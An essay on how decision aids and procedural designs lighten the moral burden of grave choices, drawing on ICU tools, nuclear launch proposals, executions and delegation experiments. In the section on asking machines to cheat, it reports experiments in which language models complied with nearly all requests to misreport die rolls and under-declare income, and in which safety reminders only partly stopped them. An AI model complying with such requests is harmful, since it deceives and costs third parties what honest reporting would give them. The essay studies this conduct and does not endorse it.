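# Should AI Decision Aids Keep the Moral Burden of Grave Choices on People?

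## What moral burden is and how a decision aid can remove it

A decision aid is a system that informs, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. Hospitals, courts, armies, immigration offices and insurers use such aids in grave choices, which have serious and hard-to-reverse effects on another person's life, liberty or health. These choices weigh on the people who make them, and an aid can lighten that burden, either by design or as a side effect of doing part of the work. People disagree about whether this is good. A decider in less distress may think more clearly, or may stop looking for reasons to doubt.

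The moral burden of a grave choice has three parts: the discomfort of choosing, the work of judging, and having to answer for the result. Suppose a 78-year-old man has been on a ventilator for three weeks after pneumonia and cannot speak for himself. His son decides on treatment for him as his surrogate, a role usually filled by a relative. The doctor runs the father's records through a prognosis program, which estimates that he has an 8% chance of being alive in six months. She has to propose continuing or stopping treatment, and the son has to agree or object.

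The doctor dreads the conversation, and the son may sleep badly for months. That dread, guilt or doubt is the felt burden. A second part is the work of judging, which includes estimating what will happen to the father and weighing what such a life would be worth to him. He once said he would rather die than live in a nursing home, but also that he wanted to see his granddaughter finish school. The third part is answerability, which means that others can ask a person for reasons and blame or sanction them. A sister will fly in next week and ask why, and a complaints board may ask too.

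The 8% covers most of the estimating but none of the weighing, and the sister is unlikely to accept it as an answer. Other systems take over the weighing instead. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, describe one they built with doctors from two Amsterdam hospitals. Thirty-six intensive-care doctors each judged 25 hypothetical patients, choosing between continuing life support, continuing it for a trial week, and withdrawing it. From those choices the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns a patient's features into a probability for each option. A doctor enters features such as age, frailty and expected impairments, and the screen shows the predicted share of colleagues who would choose each option. In the published example, 9% would continue. The family's values are entered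 as a single item with two settings, and switching it from "possibly acceptable" disabilities to "most likely unacceptable" ones cuts the modelled odds of continuing rather than withdrawing by a factor of about 27. The doctor still has to estimate how impaired the father will be.

An aid can also take away a person's sense of having chosen while leaving their formal role unchanged. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency offered six possible actions, and a simulated AI could grey out some as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last emergency every action led to a crash, so everyone had a failure to feel responsible for. People with one option made better decisions in the earlier rounds, unsurprisingly, because the aid never removed the right answer. They also felt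 less responsible afterwards, though an employer could still name such an operator as the person in charge. The researchers found no significant difference in decisions or felt responsibility between having two, four or six options. The participants were online volunteers in a simulation, and the scale measured only how responsible they felt.

A hospital could do the opposite and promise that doctors who follow the program will never face a complaint. The doctor would immediately be less answerable, but her talk with the son would be just as hard.

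People can also shed the burden without a computer. The review *Parents' experiences of being involved in medical decision-making for their child* found that a minority of parents whose children had life-limiting conditions avoided deciding altogether, or did not want to take part because it made them feel complicit in the child's death. In *Parents' dilemma*, a study of families choosing treatment for spinal muscular atrophy, a severe muscle-wasting disease, one couple left the choice to the doctor because they found the responsibility impossible, while another parent decided with his partner and felt guilty.

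### How the burden slips away, and what stays behind

People can also lose the burden without any such request. In diffusion of responsibility, each party to a decision feels less responsible because others share in it. If five clinicians and a program all lean towards withdrawal, each clinician may assume that somebody else asked what the father wanted. Sim and Choo (2026), in *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, anticipate this problem in end-of-life planning, where the patient, the surrogate, the clinician or the system's designer might be the one who should answer for the decision. They want designs that state explicitly who has the authority to decide.

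Moral distance is physical, visual or procedural separation that makes harm less vivid to the person who causes it. In *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, Villegas-Galaviz and Martin (2023) divide it into proximity distance (of space, time or culture) and bureaucratic distance, which comes from hierarchy and complicated procedure. A specialist who uses a dashboard in another city to recommend withdrawing a patient's treatment is an example of proximity distance. Bureaucratic distance can exist even within the same building, as when a clerk closes a patient's file because a score fell below a threshold. The engineer Mary Cummings uses the term "moral buffer" for an interface that creates this feeling of separation.

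Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. The doctor accepts the 8% figure without noticing that somebody copied the frailty rating from another patient's chart.

A responsibility gap is a harm caused through a machine for which no person can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004, and *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* retells his argument in two steps. A system that people programmed is no moral agent, so it cannot bear blame. If it goes on learning until its programmers cannot foresee what it will do, they cannot bear the blame either. The father's case would fit if the program had picked up some quirk that its makers could not have predicted and the doctor could not have spotted. Daniel Tigard, one of several philosophers who deny that such gaps exist, replies that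 either the harm traces back to people, who then answer for it, or it does not, and then nobody is missing from the picture. The dispute looks different once one separates blame from explanation, as *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* does in distinguishing culpability gaps from accountability gaps. The sister might accept that nobody was at fault. She would find it much harder to accept that nobody could tell her what happened. (Institutions can also err the other way and blame a person who barely controlled the system, whom Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.)

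The remaining two terms concern choices that would be hard even with perfect information. In a tragic choice, every option breaks a real moral claim. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) argues that machines should sometimes make such choices for us. It gives the example of a doctor who can save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. Whichever she saves, she fails to meet the other's claim on her. That unmet claim and her regret about it are the moral remainder, which is left even when someone has made a tragic choice as well as anyone could.

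In his 1965 essay *Ethical consistency*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams explained remainders by comparing moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and of desire. Danaher gives an example of each. A man believes that he married on a Friday and also that he married on 18 November 2017. When he sees on a calendar that the date was a Saturday, he stops believing that he married on a Friday. The same man wants to spend his summer in Aruba and also in New York. He picks Aruba and enjoys it, but he still wonders about New York. Williams thought that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire, in that the overridden obligation was real and is not cancelled by being overridden.

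Philosophers have argued from this that if remorse is fitting whatever a person does, then whatever she does is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* entry sets out the main objection, which is that remorse, unlike regret, includes a belief that one did wrong. An army medic who saves a soldier's life by amputating his leg with too little anaesthetic will feel intense regret but rightly think that she did nothing wrong. Insisting that the doctor with two patients should feel remorse, and not just regret, therefore assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. I find the objection persuasive, but it doesn't change what matters for the design of aids. Both sides agree that some bad feeling is appropriate. Both can also agree that the loser may be owed an explanation or an apology even when the decision was right, as W. D. Ross held about someone who breaks a trivial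 promise to help a person in need. An aid that displays one best option makes it easy to treat a moral conflict like the question of the wedding date, which can be settled by looking it up.

### Telling a good decision from a bad one

Testing whether lighter burdens lead to worse decisions requires a definition of "worse." Where there is a fact to get right, we can use error rates. About eight of every hundred patients with the father's score should be alive in six months, and a hospital can count how many are. Even these rates can mislead, because a patient whose doctors withdraw life support because of a bad forecast dies, which makes the forecast look correct.

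When the question is what the father would have wanted, the natural test is whether the decision matches his known wishes. Ordinary practice often fails this test, so it is a low standard to beat. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a 2026 review, reports a study across several hospitals in which patients' stated preferences for end-of-life care agreed with the orders in their records only 30.2% of the time. Poor record-keeping may explain some of the mismatch, but an inaccurate record can still affect the care a patient receives.

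Consistency means treating like cases alike. Thoral and colleagues found no significant difference between the doctors of their two hospitals, but trainee specialists gave frailty more weight than their seniors did, so a frail patient's prospects could depend on which doctor made the decision. Showing everyone the same peer percentages might reduce this difference. The researchers warn that it might also reinforce the majority view, and the majority of doctors could consistently disagree with patients. In similar experiments, members of the public chose to withdraw life support more often than doctors and nurses did.

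The last measure is whether the decider stands by the choice on reflection. Gong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting 6-month decisional regret among family surrogate decision-makers of ICU patients*, followed 336 relatives at a hospital in Hangzhou, China, and gave them a five-item regret questionnaire six months after the patient's discharge. About 49% scored in the range the researchers defined as high regret. The measure is weak because people regret bad outcomes as well as bad choices. In this study, 78% of relatives had high regret when the patient had died, against 37% when the patient was alive. A relative who feels no regret may have decided well, been lucky, or never felt that they decided anything.

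### Three reasons to leave the burden where it is

One reason to keep the burden on people is that it leads to better decisions, because someone who dreads being wrong checks the chart again. This is an empirical claim, and it does not always hold. The drone overseers did better with no choice at all, as long as the aid was right, and the parents who could not bear to choose show that dread sometimes prevents a decision.

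Another reason is respect for the person whose life is at stake. On this view, the father is owed someone who has taken his case seriously and can explain the outcome to his family, even if a formula would have reached the same result. Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot show why its criteria matter, which is roughly what the sister will ask.

The third reason concerns the decider's own moral capacities. Danaher, who does not oppose delegation, grants that people who delegate too readily may let their moral "muscles" waste. Williams thought that whether a person is admirable depends a good deal on what he feels. On that view, a doctor who felt nothing at the bedside would be worse off in some way even if her decisions were flawless.

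These reasons can conflict. If the program were better than the doctor at both estimating and weighing, the aim of making better decisions would be a reason for her to follow it and stop fretting, but the sister might still want a person to be responsible for the outcome. A junior doctor who has never made such a decision unaided may need the practice, though her patients would be worse off for it. Respect for the father could even be a reason to relieve his son of the burden, since the father might have hated the thought of his son carrying it.

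### From asking for information to handing over the matter

How much burden an aid removes also depends on how people use it. Mühlhoff (2026), in *From delegation to moral abdication*, sorts uses of large language models by how much judgement the user hands over and how much epistemic control the user keeps, meaning command of the knowledge behind the answer. The father's doctor might ask a chatbot for survival figures for patients like him and read the studies herself, handing over little judgement and keeping control. She might ask what she ought to do and then test the reasons against what she knows of the family. Or she might paste in the chart, take the recommendation, and have the chatbot draft the letter to the son. The chat window looks much the same in all three cases. Mühlhoff's own cases are automated grading and the ending of contracts in public administration, where interfaces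 and institutional framing hide how much judgement people have given up. He holds that the model must remain a tool, used by a person who judges independently and can justify the decision and take responsibility for it. Otherwise, delegation threatens to become moral abdication.

Other work draws the line in similar places. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, grades a conversation as moderate delegation when the user asks "what should I do" repeatedly, typically three or more times, and gets specific actions instead of help thinking the choice through. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) separates consulting a model from deferring to it and from delegating to it, and says researchers have to determine case by case when the model's output replaces the user's reasoning.

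A person's formal role is a poor guide to whether they still carry the moral burden. The drone overseers who were given one option could have rejected it, but they almost never did. Faas and colleagues call such leftover choices pseudo-choices. For clinical use, *Accountability for large language models in health care* sets a more demanding test of oversight, requiring that clinicians have the time, authority and workflow support to question and overrule an output.

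Anyone sizing up a design that lightens a grave choice, whether it is a launch procedure, a bail tool or a ventilator protocol, can ask the same four questions about it:

1. Which part of the burden did the design remove, and which did it keep: the discomfort, the work of judging, or answerability?
2. What happened to the quality of the decisions, on whichever measures fit the case?
3. What did it cost the decider, in distress, effort, blame or lost practice?
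4. What did it mean for the person on the receiving end, including whether anyone could still tell them why?

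## Designs older than AI: Fisher's nuclear-code proposal and the firing squad's blank round

In 1981 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, proposed a launch procedure for American nuclear weapons that would have made the felt burden about as heavy as it can be. An officer accompanies the president with a black case that holds the codes needed to launch. Fisher wanted the codes put in a capsule and implanted next to the heart of a volunteer, who would carry a butcher knife. To launch, the president would first have to kill the volunteer with his own hands. *The Heart of Deterrence* (Wellerstein, 2012) reprints Fisher's passage from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

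Fisher worried that jargon would let a president order a nuclear war without picturing a dead person. He imagined a president announcing at a staff meeting, "On SIOP Plan One, the decision is affirmative" (the SIOP was the American plan for nuclear war). The capsule would make the president picture a death, which would make the decision more uncomfortable without changing the president's authority, information or accountability.

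When Fisher described the idea to friends in the Pentagon, they were appalled. Having to kill someone, they said, "would distort the President's judgment. He might never push the button." Galchen (2025) points out in *Why Don't We Take Nuclear Weapons Seriously?* that nobody has ever adopted the proposal.

### Does discomfort inform a judgement or distort it?

If a president has concluded that tens of millions must die, one more death should not sway him. So if having to kill George changes his mind, either the decision to launch or the change of mind was a mistake. Fisher thought the president was wrong to order the launch, because he had approved a phrase without taking in what it meant. Fisher's friends thought the mistake was backing out, since disgust at stabbing a man would stop a justified launch as easily as a reckless one.

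Some psychological research supports the friends. Medical Xpress (2011) reported a Michigan State University experiment in which people in a three-dimensional simulation saw a runaway boxcar that would kill five people unless they diverted it towards one. About 90% pulled the switch. Yet most people say it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge with their own hands, even when that is the only way to save the five. The death toll is the same in both cases, so part of the reluctance is about the manner of killing, which Fisher's knife would change.

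Fisher can reply that the president's feelings are already distorted. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), 2,957 American adults read about an invented ground war with Iran that the United States was going to win. They could continue the war and lose between 100 and 40,000 American troops, depending on the scenario, or end the American losses with a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. People who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to use them as the projected troop deaths rose. A strike that cut those deaths from 8,000 to zero won more support than one that cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, though each would save 8,000 troops. When the researchers offered the 100,000-death and 2-million-death strikes together, more people chose the one that would kill 100,000, as Scientific American reported, presumably because it now looked moderate. The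 participants were online volunteers, not presidents, but feelings that respond to "our troops" and to which other options are offered are a poor guide to how many people will die.

Having to kill George would not fix this, because it would feel the same whether the strike was going to kill 100,000 people or 2 million. The feeling would not help the president judge the size of the harm, or whether the warning of an enemy attack is genuine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president would launch in 90% of the crises where launching was right and in 10% of those where it was wrong. If George simply makes launching harder, both figures might halve, to 45% and 5%. The president would be more reluctant but no better at telling the cases apart, since he would still be nine times as likely to launch when he should as when he shouldn't. The discomfort would improve his judgement if it instead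 made him stop and ask whether the radar is reliable, which might change the figures to 85% and 2%.

A safeguard that slows good and bad launches alike can still be worth having, because a mistaken nuclear war is so much worse than most alternatives. In 1960 a radar in Greenland registered the rising moon as a Soviet missile launch. But the safeguard could weaken deterrence. An enemy who knew about George might decide that retaliation would never come, and the weapons would then fail at the one purpose their defenders claim for them. Wellerstein thinks the problem is deterrence itself, because it needs leaders who are both coldly calculating and terrified, and very few people can be both.

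The physicist and Nobel laureate Owen Chamberlain proposed a milder scheme in the mid-1980s, which Wellerstein also describes. Each superpower's 200 most important political and military figures would send a family member to live in the other country. No leader would have to kill anyone by hand, and leaders would fear for their relatives even on ordinary days, when they are deciding how to act in a future crisis. But the scheme relies on leaders' concern for their own relatives and does nothing to make a stranger's death more vivid.

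Galchen describes a less theatrical proposal from the political scientist Rose McDermott, who would have a leader work through a checklist with questions such as how confident he is that the incoming attack is real. The checklist would require more judgment from the leader without changing the dread he feels. It is the only one of these designs aimed directly at telling a real attack from a false alarm.

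### The blank round and the divided execution

Executions in the United States have long used designs that, unlike Fisher's proposal, distance people from the killing they carry out. According to the Utah Department of Corrections' *Execution Date Set Press Release*, Utah's firing squad has five anonymous police officers who stand behind a brick wall with gun ports. Four rifles hold live rounds and one holds a blank, and the officers do not know which rifle has the blank.

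With one blank among five rifles, each officer has a one-in-five chance of not having shot the prisoner. That doubt offers little comfort, and it may end when they fire. A blank kicks much less than a live round, and an experienced shooter can feel the difference, according to We Are The Mighty. One officer would then know he had fired the blank, and the other four would know they had fired live rounds. South Carolina loads all three of its rifles with live rounds. Idaho, where the firing squad became the main method of execution in July 2026, also issues live rounds to all three of its shooters, according to Luck (2026), in *Idaho releases protocol for execution by firing squad*. Earlier that year, the state had been looking to automate the shooting, according to Irving (2026), in *Idaho's New Firing Squad Prepares to Fire*.

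Lethal injection has its own version of the blank round. For a series of executions in 2017, Arkansas planned to have two staff members each push drugs through a tube without knowing which dose would kill, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Amid Arkansas death penalty debate, concern for the executioners*. That raises each person's chance of not having given the fatal dose to one in two. Neither figure changes what the person agreed to do. An officer who fires at a man's chest, knowing that his rifle probably holds a live round, has made the same choice whichever rifle he got.

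Prisons also divide the work of an execution. In *Moral Disengagement in State Executions*, the psychologist Albert Bandura describes strap-down teams in which two people each fasten a leg, two each fasten an arm and part of the torso, and a fifth secures the head. A San Quentin guard who had strapped down legs at 126 executions told an interviewer that he wasn't the executioner.

Bandura calls this moral disengagement, the ways people switch off the self-reproach that would normally stop them. He lists eight, among them moral justification, euphemism, spreading or passing on responsibility, and treating the victim as less than human. Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005) tested the idea in *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* by comparing three groups of staff at penitentiaries in three Southern states: execution teams, support teams who comfort the families of the victim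 and the prisoner, and guards who had no part in executions. Michael Osofsky had begun interviewing guards as a teenager and had done 246 interviews by 2003, according to La Nación's *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables*. In a questionnaire, the researchers asked staff how far they agreed with 19 statements, such as that murderers have forfeited the right to live.

The executioners scored highest on moral, social and economic justifications, on denying personal responsibility, and on dehumanising the prisoners. The support teams rejected such views, and the uninvolved guards rejected them less firmly. This fits the theory that people disengage in order to do the job. The lecture notes *Moral Disengagement* suggest another explanation that fits equally well, which is that people who already think executions are justified may be the ones who join the team. A single round of interviews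 cannot separate the two. Bandura reports that support staff became more disengaged as they took part in more executions. This is some evidence against pure self-selection, though these staff were also hearing victims' families describe the murders.

Chiappetta and Johnson (2021), in *It's Not Gonna Leave Any Scars*, analysed three earlier books and articles on execution teams and concluded that the process only partly insulates officers from stress. One executioner told researchers that the first execution had shaken him but the next few had not: "It affected me that it didn't affect me." The Death Penalty Information Center's *Hidden Casualties* describes earlier executioners who had migraines or fainting spells around the time of executions, and two who killed themselves. It also describes a rule of silence under which some team members never told their own families, so the anonymity that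 shields officers from blame also isolates them.

The squad does not decide whether the prisoner dies, so a blank round cannot make that decision worse. But responsibility is also diluted among the people who do decide. Bandura cites research showing that jurors in capital trials tend to feel that the sentencing instructions left them no choice and that appeal judges will settle the matter anyway. A retiring warden suggested that if jurors had to draw straws to see who started the injection, "there wouldn't be as many executions." This is, in effect, Fisher's proposal applied to juries. The Pentagon objection applies too, since the jurors' new reluctance would improve sentencing only if it mainly prevented death sentences that were wrong.

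NPR's *Carrying out executions took a secret toll on workers* (2022) profiled people whose views on the death penalty shifted after they had worked on executions, too late to change the outcome for those prisoners. They may have learned something the public does not know, or the work may have worn them down.

### What upsetting choices do to thinking

Presidents and executioners are too few and too secretive to experiment on, but psychologists have studied smaller choices. The most useful work is by Mary Frances Luce, John Payne and James Bettman on emotional trade-off difficulty, their term for the distress of having to give up some of one thing you care about to get more of another.

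*Choice Processing in Emotionally Difficult Decisions* (1997) asked people to choose which of several needy children a charity would support, and recorded what information they looked at and in what order. When the choice was more upsetting, people looked at more information, and they tended more to compare all the children on one feature before moving on to the next. Going feature by feature lets a person be thorough without facing the fact that helping the sickest child means abandoning the youngest. So discomfort did make people work harder, but some of that work went into avoiding the painful trade-off.

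Luce's *Choosing to avoid* (1998) found in two experiments that when a choice was more upsetting, such as how much safety to give up for other benefits in a car, more people took an avoidant option, such as keeping what they already had. Choosing the status quo spares a person from confronting the trade-off. Luce, Payne and Bettman's *Emotional Trade-Off Difficulty and Choice* (1999) found in three experiments that people were more inclined to give up a better price to protect quality when the quality was emotionally loaded, or when they stood to lose some of it. This held even after the researchers allowed for how much each person said quality mattered to them. People were therefore departing from their own stated priorities, which is about as close as this research gets to showing distortion.

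Later experiments point the same way. People tend to postpone upsetting trade-offs, and consumers whom researchers had prompted to think abstractly felt less negative emotion and were less drawn to the status quo. The second result is awkward for Fisher, who wanted to make the decision more concrete, because it suggests that vivid detail makes people more likely to leave things as they are. When the choice is whether to launch nuclear weapons, that usually means peace, but for the 78-year-old father it means another week on the ventilator.

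His doctor might respond to her dread just as the people in the charity experiment did. She rereads the kidney results and lung scans and checks the frailty score again, but puts off weighing an 8% chance of surviving six months against his remark about nursing homes. Then she suggests waiting until Monday. Waiting may be right if the weekend will show whether his lungs are recovering. It may also be a way to avoid the choice, like keeping the old car. Most of this evidence comes from people choosing products on paper, with nobody's life at stake, so it shows a tendency but gives little idea of how strong it is at a bedside.

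Other research is more favorable to feelings. In the 1990s Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues had people draw cards from four decks, two of which lost money in the long run. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, even before they could explain what was wrong with it. Patients with damage to a part of the frontal lobe that links emotion to choice showed no such response and kept losing. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) later questioned players more closely and found that they knew more, and earlier, than the original researchers had thought, so the sweating may have accompanied their knowledge without producing it. The players also had dozens of draws and saw at once whether each won or lost money. A doctor who withdraws life support never learns how the patient would have done with continued treatment, so her dread has had little chance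 to become accurate.

Whether a feeling helps also depends on where it came from. *Emotion and Decision Making* (2015), a review by Jennifer Lerner and colleagues, separates integral emotion, which the choice itself causes, from incidental emotion, which carries over from something else. The doctor's fear of ending a life that the father would have wanted is integral. If she lost a patient yesterday or quarrelled with the ward manager this morning, any gloom left over is incidental and gives her no information about the father.

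Incidental feelings are the clearest candidates for removal, though their effects can be smaller than those described in textbooks. In a 1983 study, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore telephoned people on sunny and rainy days. People called on sunny days rated their whole lives more highly, unless the caller first drew attention to the weather. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless (2013) found no reliable sign of this pattern in survey answers from over a million Americans.

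The president's horror at killing George, the volunteer carrying the codes, doesn't fit neatly into either category. It would be related to the decision because the launch procedure would cause it, but it would be horror at a killing that Fisher had added to the choice. Fisher hoped it would substitute for the horror the president ought to feel about the millions who would die. A hospital that wanted its doctors to feel the weight of withdrawing life support could try something similar by having them sign a form beside the patient's photograph. The photograph would at least be of the right person, but it wouldn't show whether he had wanted to live or die.

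### Why agonising looks like wisdom

Other people also notice a decider's discomfort and judge the decider by it. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) asked people to assess a hospital administrator named Robert. In one version, he had to decide whether to spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a dying boy or on other hospital needs. Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off because it sets something people hold sacred, a child's life, against money. In another version, he faced a tragic choice, with one liver for two dying boys. Some readers learned that Robert decided quickly and easily, others that he found the decision hard and took a long time.

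Readers thought better of Robert when he took his time in the tragic case but worse of him when he did so in the taboo case, even if he ended up saving the boy. They objected to his treating the question as open.

*Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, by Carmen Tanner and Martin Hanselmann, reports that people found taboo trade-offs upsetting but easy to decide, and tragic trade-offs upsetting and hard. A person may therefore be distressed by a decision without finding it difficult.

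Readers of the Robert story were judging his character, and their judgement is partly reasonable. Someone who picks between two dying boys in ten seconds probably doesn't see what the losing family is owed. But readers gave Robert credit for deliberating at length without knowing how he spent the time. He might have asked the surgeons which boy was more likely to survive the operation, or he might not have thought about the choice at all.

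Time spent is a bad measure of thought for other reasons as well. Hard cases take longer and go wrong more often, so the decisions that took longest in a hospital's records could easily be the least accurate. *Complicating Choice* (2011), by Rom Schrift, Oded Netzer and Ran Kivetz, reports five studies in which people made an important choice harder for themselves when it seemed too easy, apparently because they expected important choices to take effort. People can also pause for longer simply because they know observers reward it.

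This matters for decision aids because speed is one of their main selling points. A program that ranks two patients for a liver in half a second will look callous even if its ranking is excellent, and a hospital could make it look wiser by adding a delay and a progress bar, without changing the ranking.

The father's doctor could take three days to make her recommendation. She might call his old friends to find out how serious he had been about nursing homes, or she might leave the file unopened. Either way, when his sister flies in, she will hear that the doctor thought about it for three days.

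## Experiments on delegating a choice to a machine

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published an experiment in which New York students sat alone in small rooms and talked over an intercom. During the conversation, one recorded voice began to choke and stammer as if the speaker were having a seizure. Among students who believed nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the fit ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. Darley and Latané attributed the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Many of the students who hadn't gone for help had trembling hands and sweaty palms when the experimenter came in, and if anything they seemed more upset than those who had.

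### Handing an unfair choice to another person

Someone with an unpleasant decision to make can often pass it on to someone else. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) had people repeatedly either decide how much money to share with a recipient or hire an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

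In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured who gets blamed when one person delegates a choice to another. They put students in Zurich into groups of four with 20 points to divide. Player A could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to himself and player B and 1 each to the other two. He could also leave the choice to B, who would gain just as much from the unfair split and had to decide. One of the other two players could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the rest of the group.

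When player A passed the decision to player B and B chose the unfair split, the losers punished mainly B and almost spared A. Players in A's position delegated three times as often when the others could punish as when they couldn't, so they were largely trying to avoid being held responsible for the result. Delegating also earned them more, because enough Bs chose the unfair split. Over ten rounds, the losers did not come to blame A more, and the As delegated increasingly often. In one variant, A could hand the decision to a computerised die that picked the unfair split 40% of the time. Delegating to the die shifted some of the blame, but less than delegating to a person did.

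Using a go-between doesn't always protect deciders from punishment. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott had some deciders announce an unfair split themselves and others use a spokesperson. Recipients punished both the decider and the spokesperson more when a spokesperson announced the split, apparently because of how the spokespeople phrased it.

### Asking a machine to cheat

Delegating a dishonest act to a computer program might make it easier on the conscience, even though a program seems a poor target for blame because nobody can take points away from it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that tested this. In the basic task, a standard one in behavioural science, a person sees ten die rolls, one at a time, reports each number, and earns one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same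 ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and a person who reported ten sixes earned 60.

The first experiment assigned 597 Americans either to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a simple program through one of three interfaces.

| Who reports, and how | What the person had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Enter each of the ten numbers | about 95% |
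| A program, by explicit rules | State which number to report for each face of the die | about 75% |
| A program, by training data | Pick one of three example sets: honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | about 50% |
| A program, by goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The most a person could gain by cheating was 25 cents under every arrangement, so money doesn't explain the differences. Köbis and colleagues attribute them to the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest or being seen that way by others. To cheat with rules, a person has to write an instruction like "if the roll is 3, report 6", which is plainly a lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to put the lie into words, because the program works out what to report.

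This explains why the dial led to more cheating than the rules. It doesn't explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% when people wrote rules, since writing a false rule is an explicit lie. The researchers hadn't expected that drop. Perhaps it is easier to write a false rule once, in advance, than to enter a false number ten times while looking at the true one.

The 15% figure also needs some care, because only one of the seven dial settings counted as honest, and a person who set the dial at random would have been classed as honest about 14% of the time. Someone who moved it one step from "maximize accuracy" counted as a partial cheat, which seems harsh. But full cheating also became more common with the vaguer interfaces, and the pattern held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported numbers instead of these categories, so the order of the four conditions matters more than the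 exact percentage.

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. The researchers had predicted that more of them would delegate when the interface was vague, as they would if they wanted an excuse to cheat. About half delegated whichever interface they had, and those who did cheated at nearly the same rates as before. So people didn't seek out a vague interface in order to cheat, but they cheated more when given one.

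A hospital could set up a similar situation without meaning to. A manager who wants to free beds could write a rule that sends frail patients home after ten days, and would have to see that instruction in writing. The manager could instead set a scheduling program to "maximise available beds" and never find out which patients it sent home early.

The weak point in the moral-cost explanation is that nobody observed the cost. Köbis and colleagues asked participants many questions about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so they infer from behaviour that delegating eased people's consciences. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* provides some indirect support. In that experiment, people dividing money could involve an AI, and those who did gave the recipient significantly less. People with more prosocial leanings, who should find it more painful to break a norm of fairness,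 were more likely to involve the AI, so the result doesn't simply reflect selfish people being more willing to use it. If that carries over to hospitals, the doctors most troubled by a decision may be the most eager to have a program share it.

### Machines refuse less often than people do

Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary language, which can be as precise or as vague as the writer likes. Scientific American quotes one participant who told the AI that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for a human agent and for a machine agent. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the rate with explicit rules, but outside raters put the share at 40%. Participants did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans.

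The researchers gave the instructions to 975 people, whom they paid to follow orders, and to large language models. When told to cheat fully, about half of the people refused outright and reported honestly, at a cost to themselves. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. The gap remained when the researchers swapped the instructions, so that machines received those written for humans and vice versa.

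In a second task, about taxes, participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. Here people did ask machines to cheat slightly more than human agents, telling machines to declare 83% of income on average and human agents 85%. Models complied with about 60% of requests for full cheating across the tax experiments, while human agents complied with 25% to 40% across both tasks.

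Companies have since replaced all four models, so the compliance rates are out of date. The point about a subordinate's reluctance still holds. When a doctor tells a nurse to do something shameful, the nurse may feel the discomfort that the doctor has avoided, and may refuse. If a program does the job, nobody's reluctance can stop it unless its makers have built in a substitute.

Köbis and colleagues tried to stop the models from cheating by adding reminders to their instructions. The reminders were a general statement that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting the die is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting rolls. Each went either in the system-level instructions, which the service's operator controls, or at the end of the user's message. GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly stopped cheating whichever reminder it got. In the die task, the other three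 mostly went on cheating unless the outright ban came at the end of the user's message. Such bans are an impractical safeguard because someone has to foresee the misdeed and write a ban for each task.

The researchers also suggest designing for the person who gives the instructions. After trying all the options, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated. Having people do the task themselves by default might therefore be only a small inconvenience, at least when the task takes a few minutes, but a doctor with thirty patients would be much harder to persuade.

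### When only one option is left

People in the die experiments kept full control over how honest to be. In the drone study by Faas and colleagues, the AI took most of the control from some participants by greying out all but one of the six actions. Participants had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. Afterwards they rated, on a seven-point scale, statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

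Participants with only one available action felt less responsible. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it, and they decided faster. The number of options made no significant difference to how responsible people thought the developer was.

Surprisingly, people with two options did no better than people with six. If everyone had been guessing, cutting six options to two would have raised the success rate from 17% to 50%. Presumably participants could already rule out the obviously bad actions, and the hard part was choosing between the last two plausible ones, which the AI left to them. The study had only enough people to detect medium-sized differences, so it may have missed smaller ones between two, four and six options.

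Organisations put a person in charge of an automated system partly to catch its mistakes and partly so that somebody is responsible. The restriction made the process safer only when it left the person no real choice, and the person then stopped feeling responsible. In the nine rounds that the researchers scored for accuracy, a person with one option could not improve on the AI, but could do worse by rejecting that option or running out of time.

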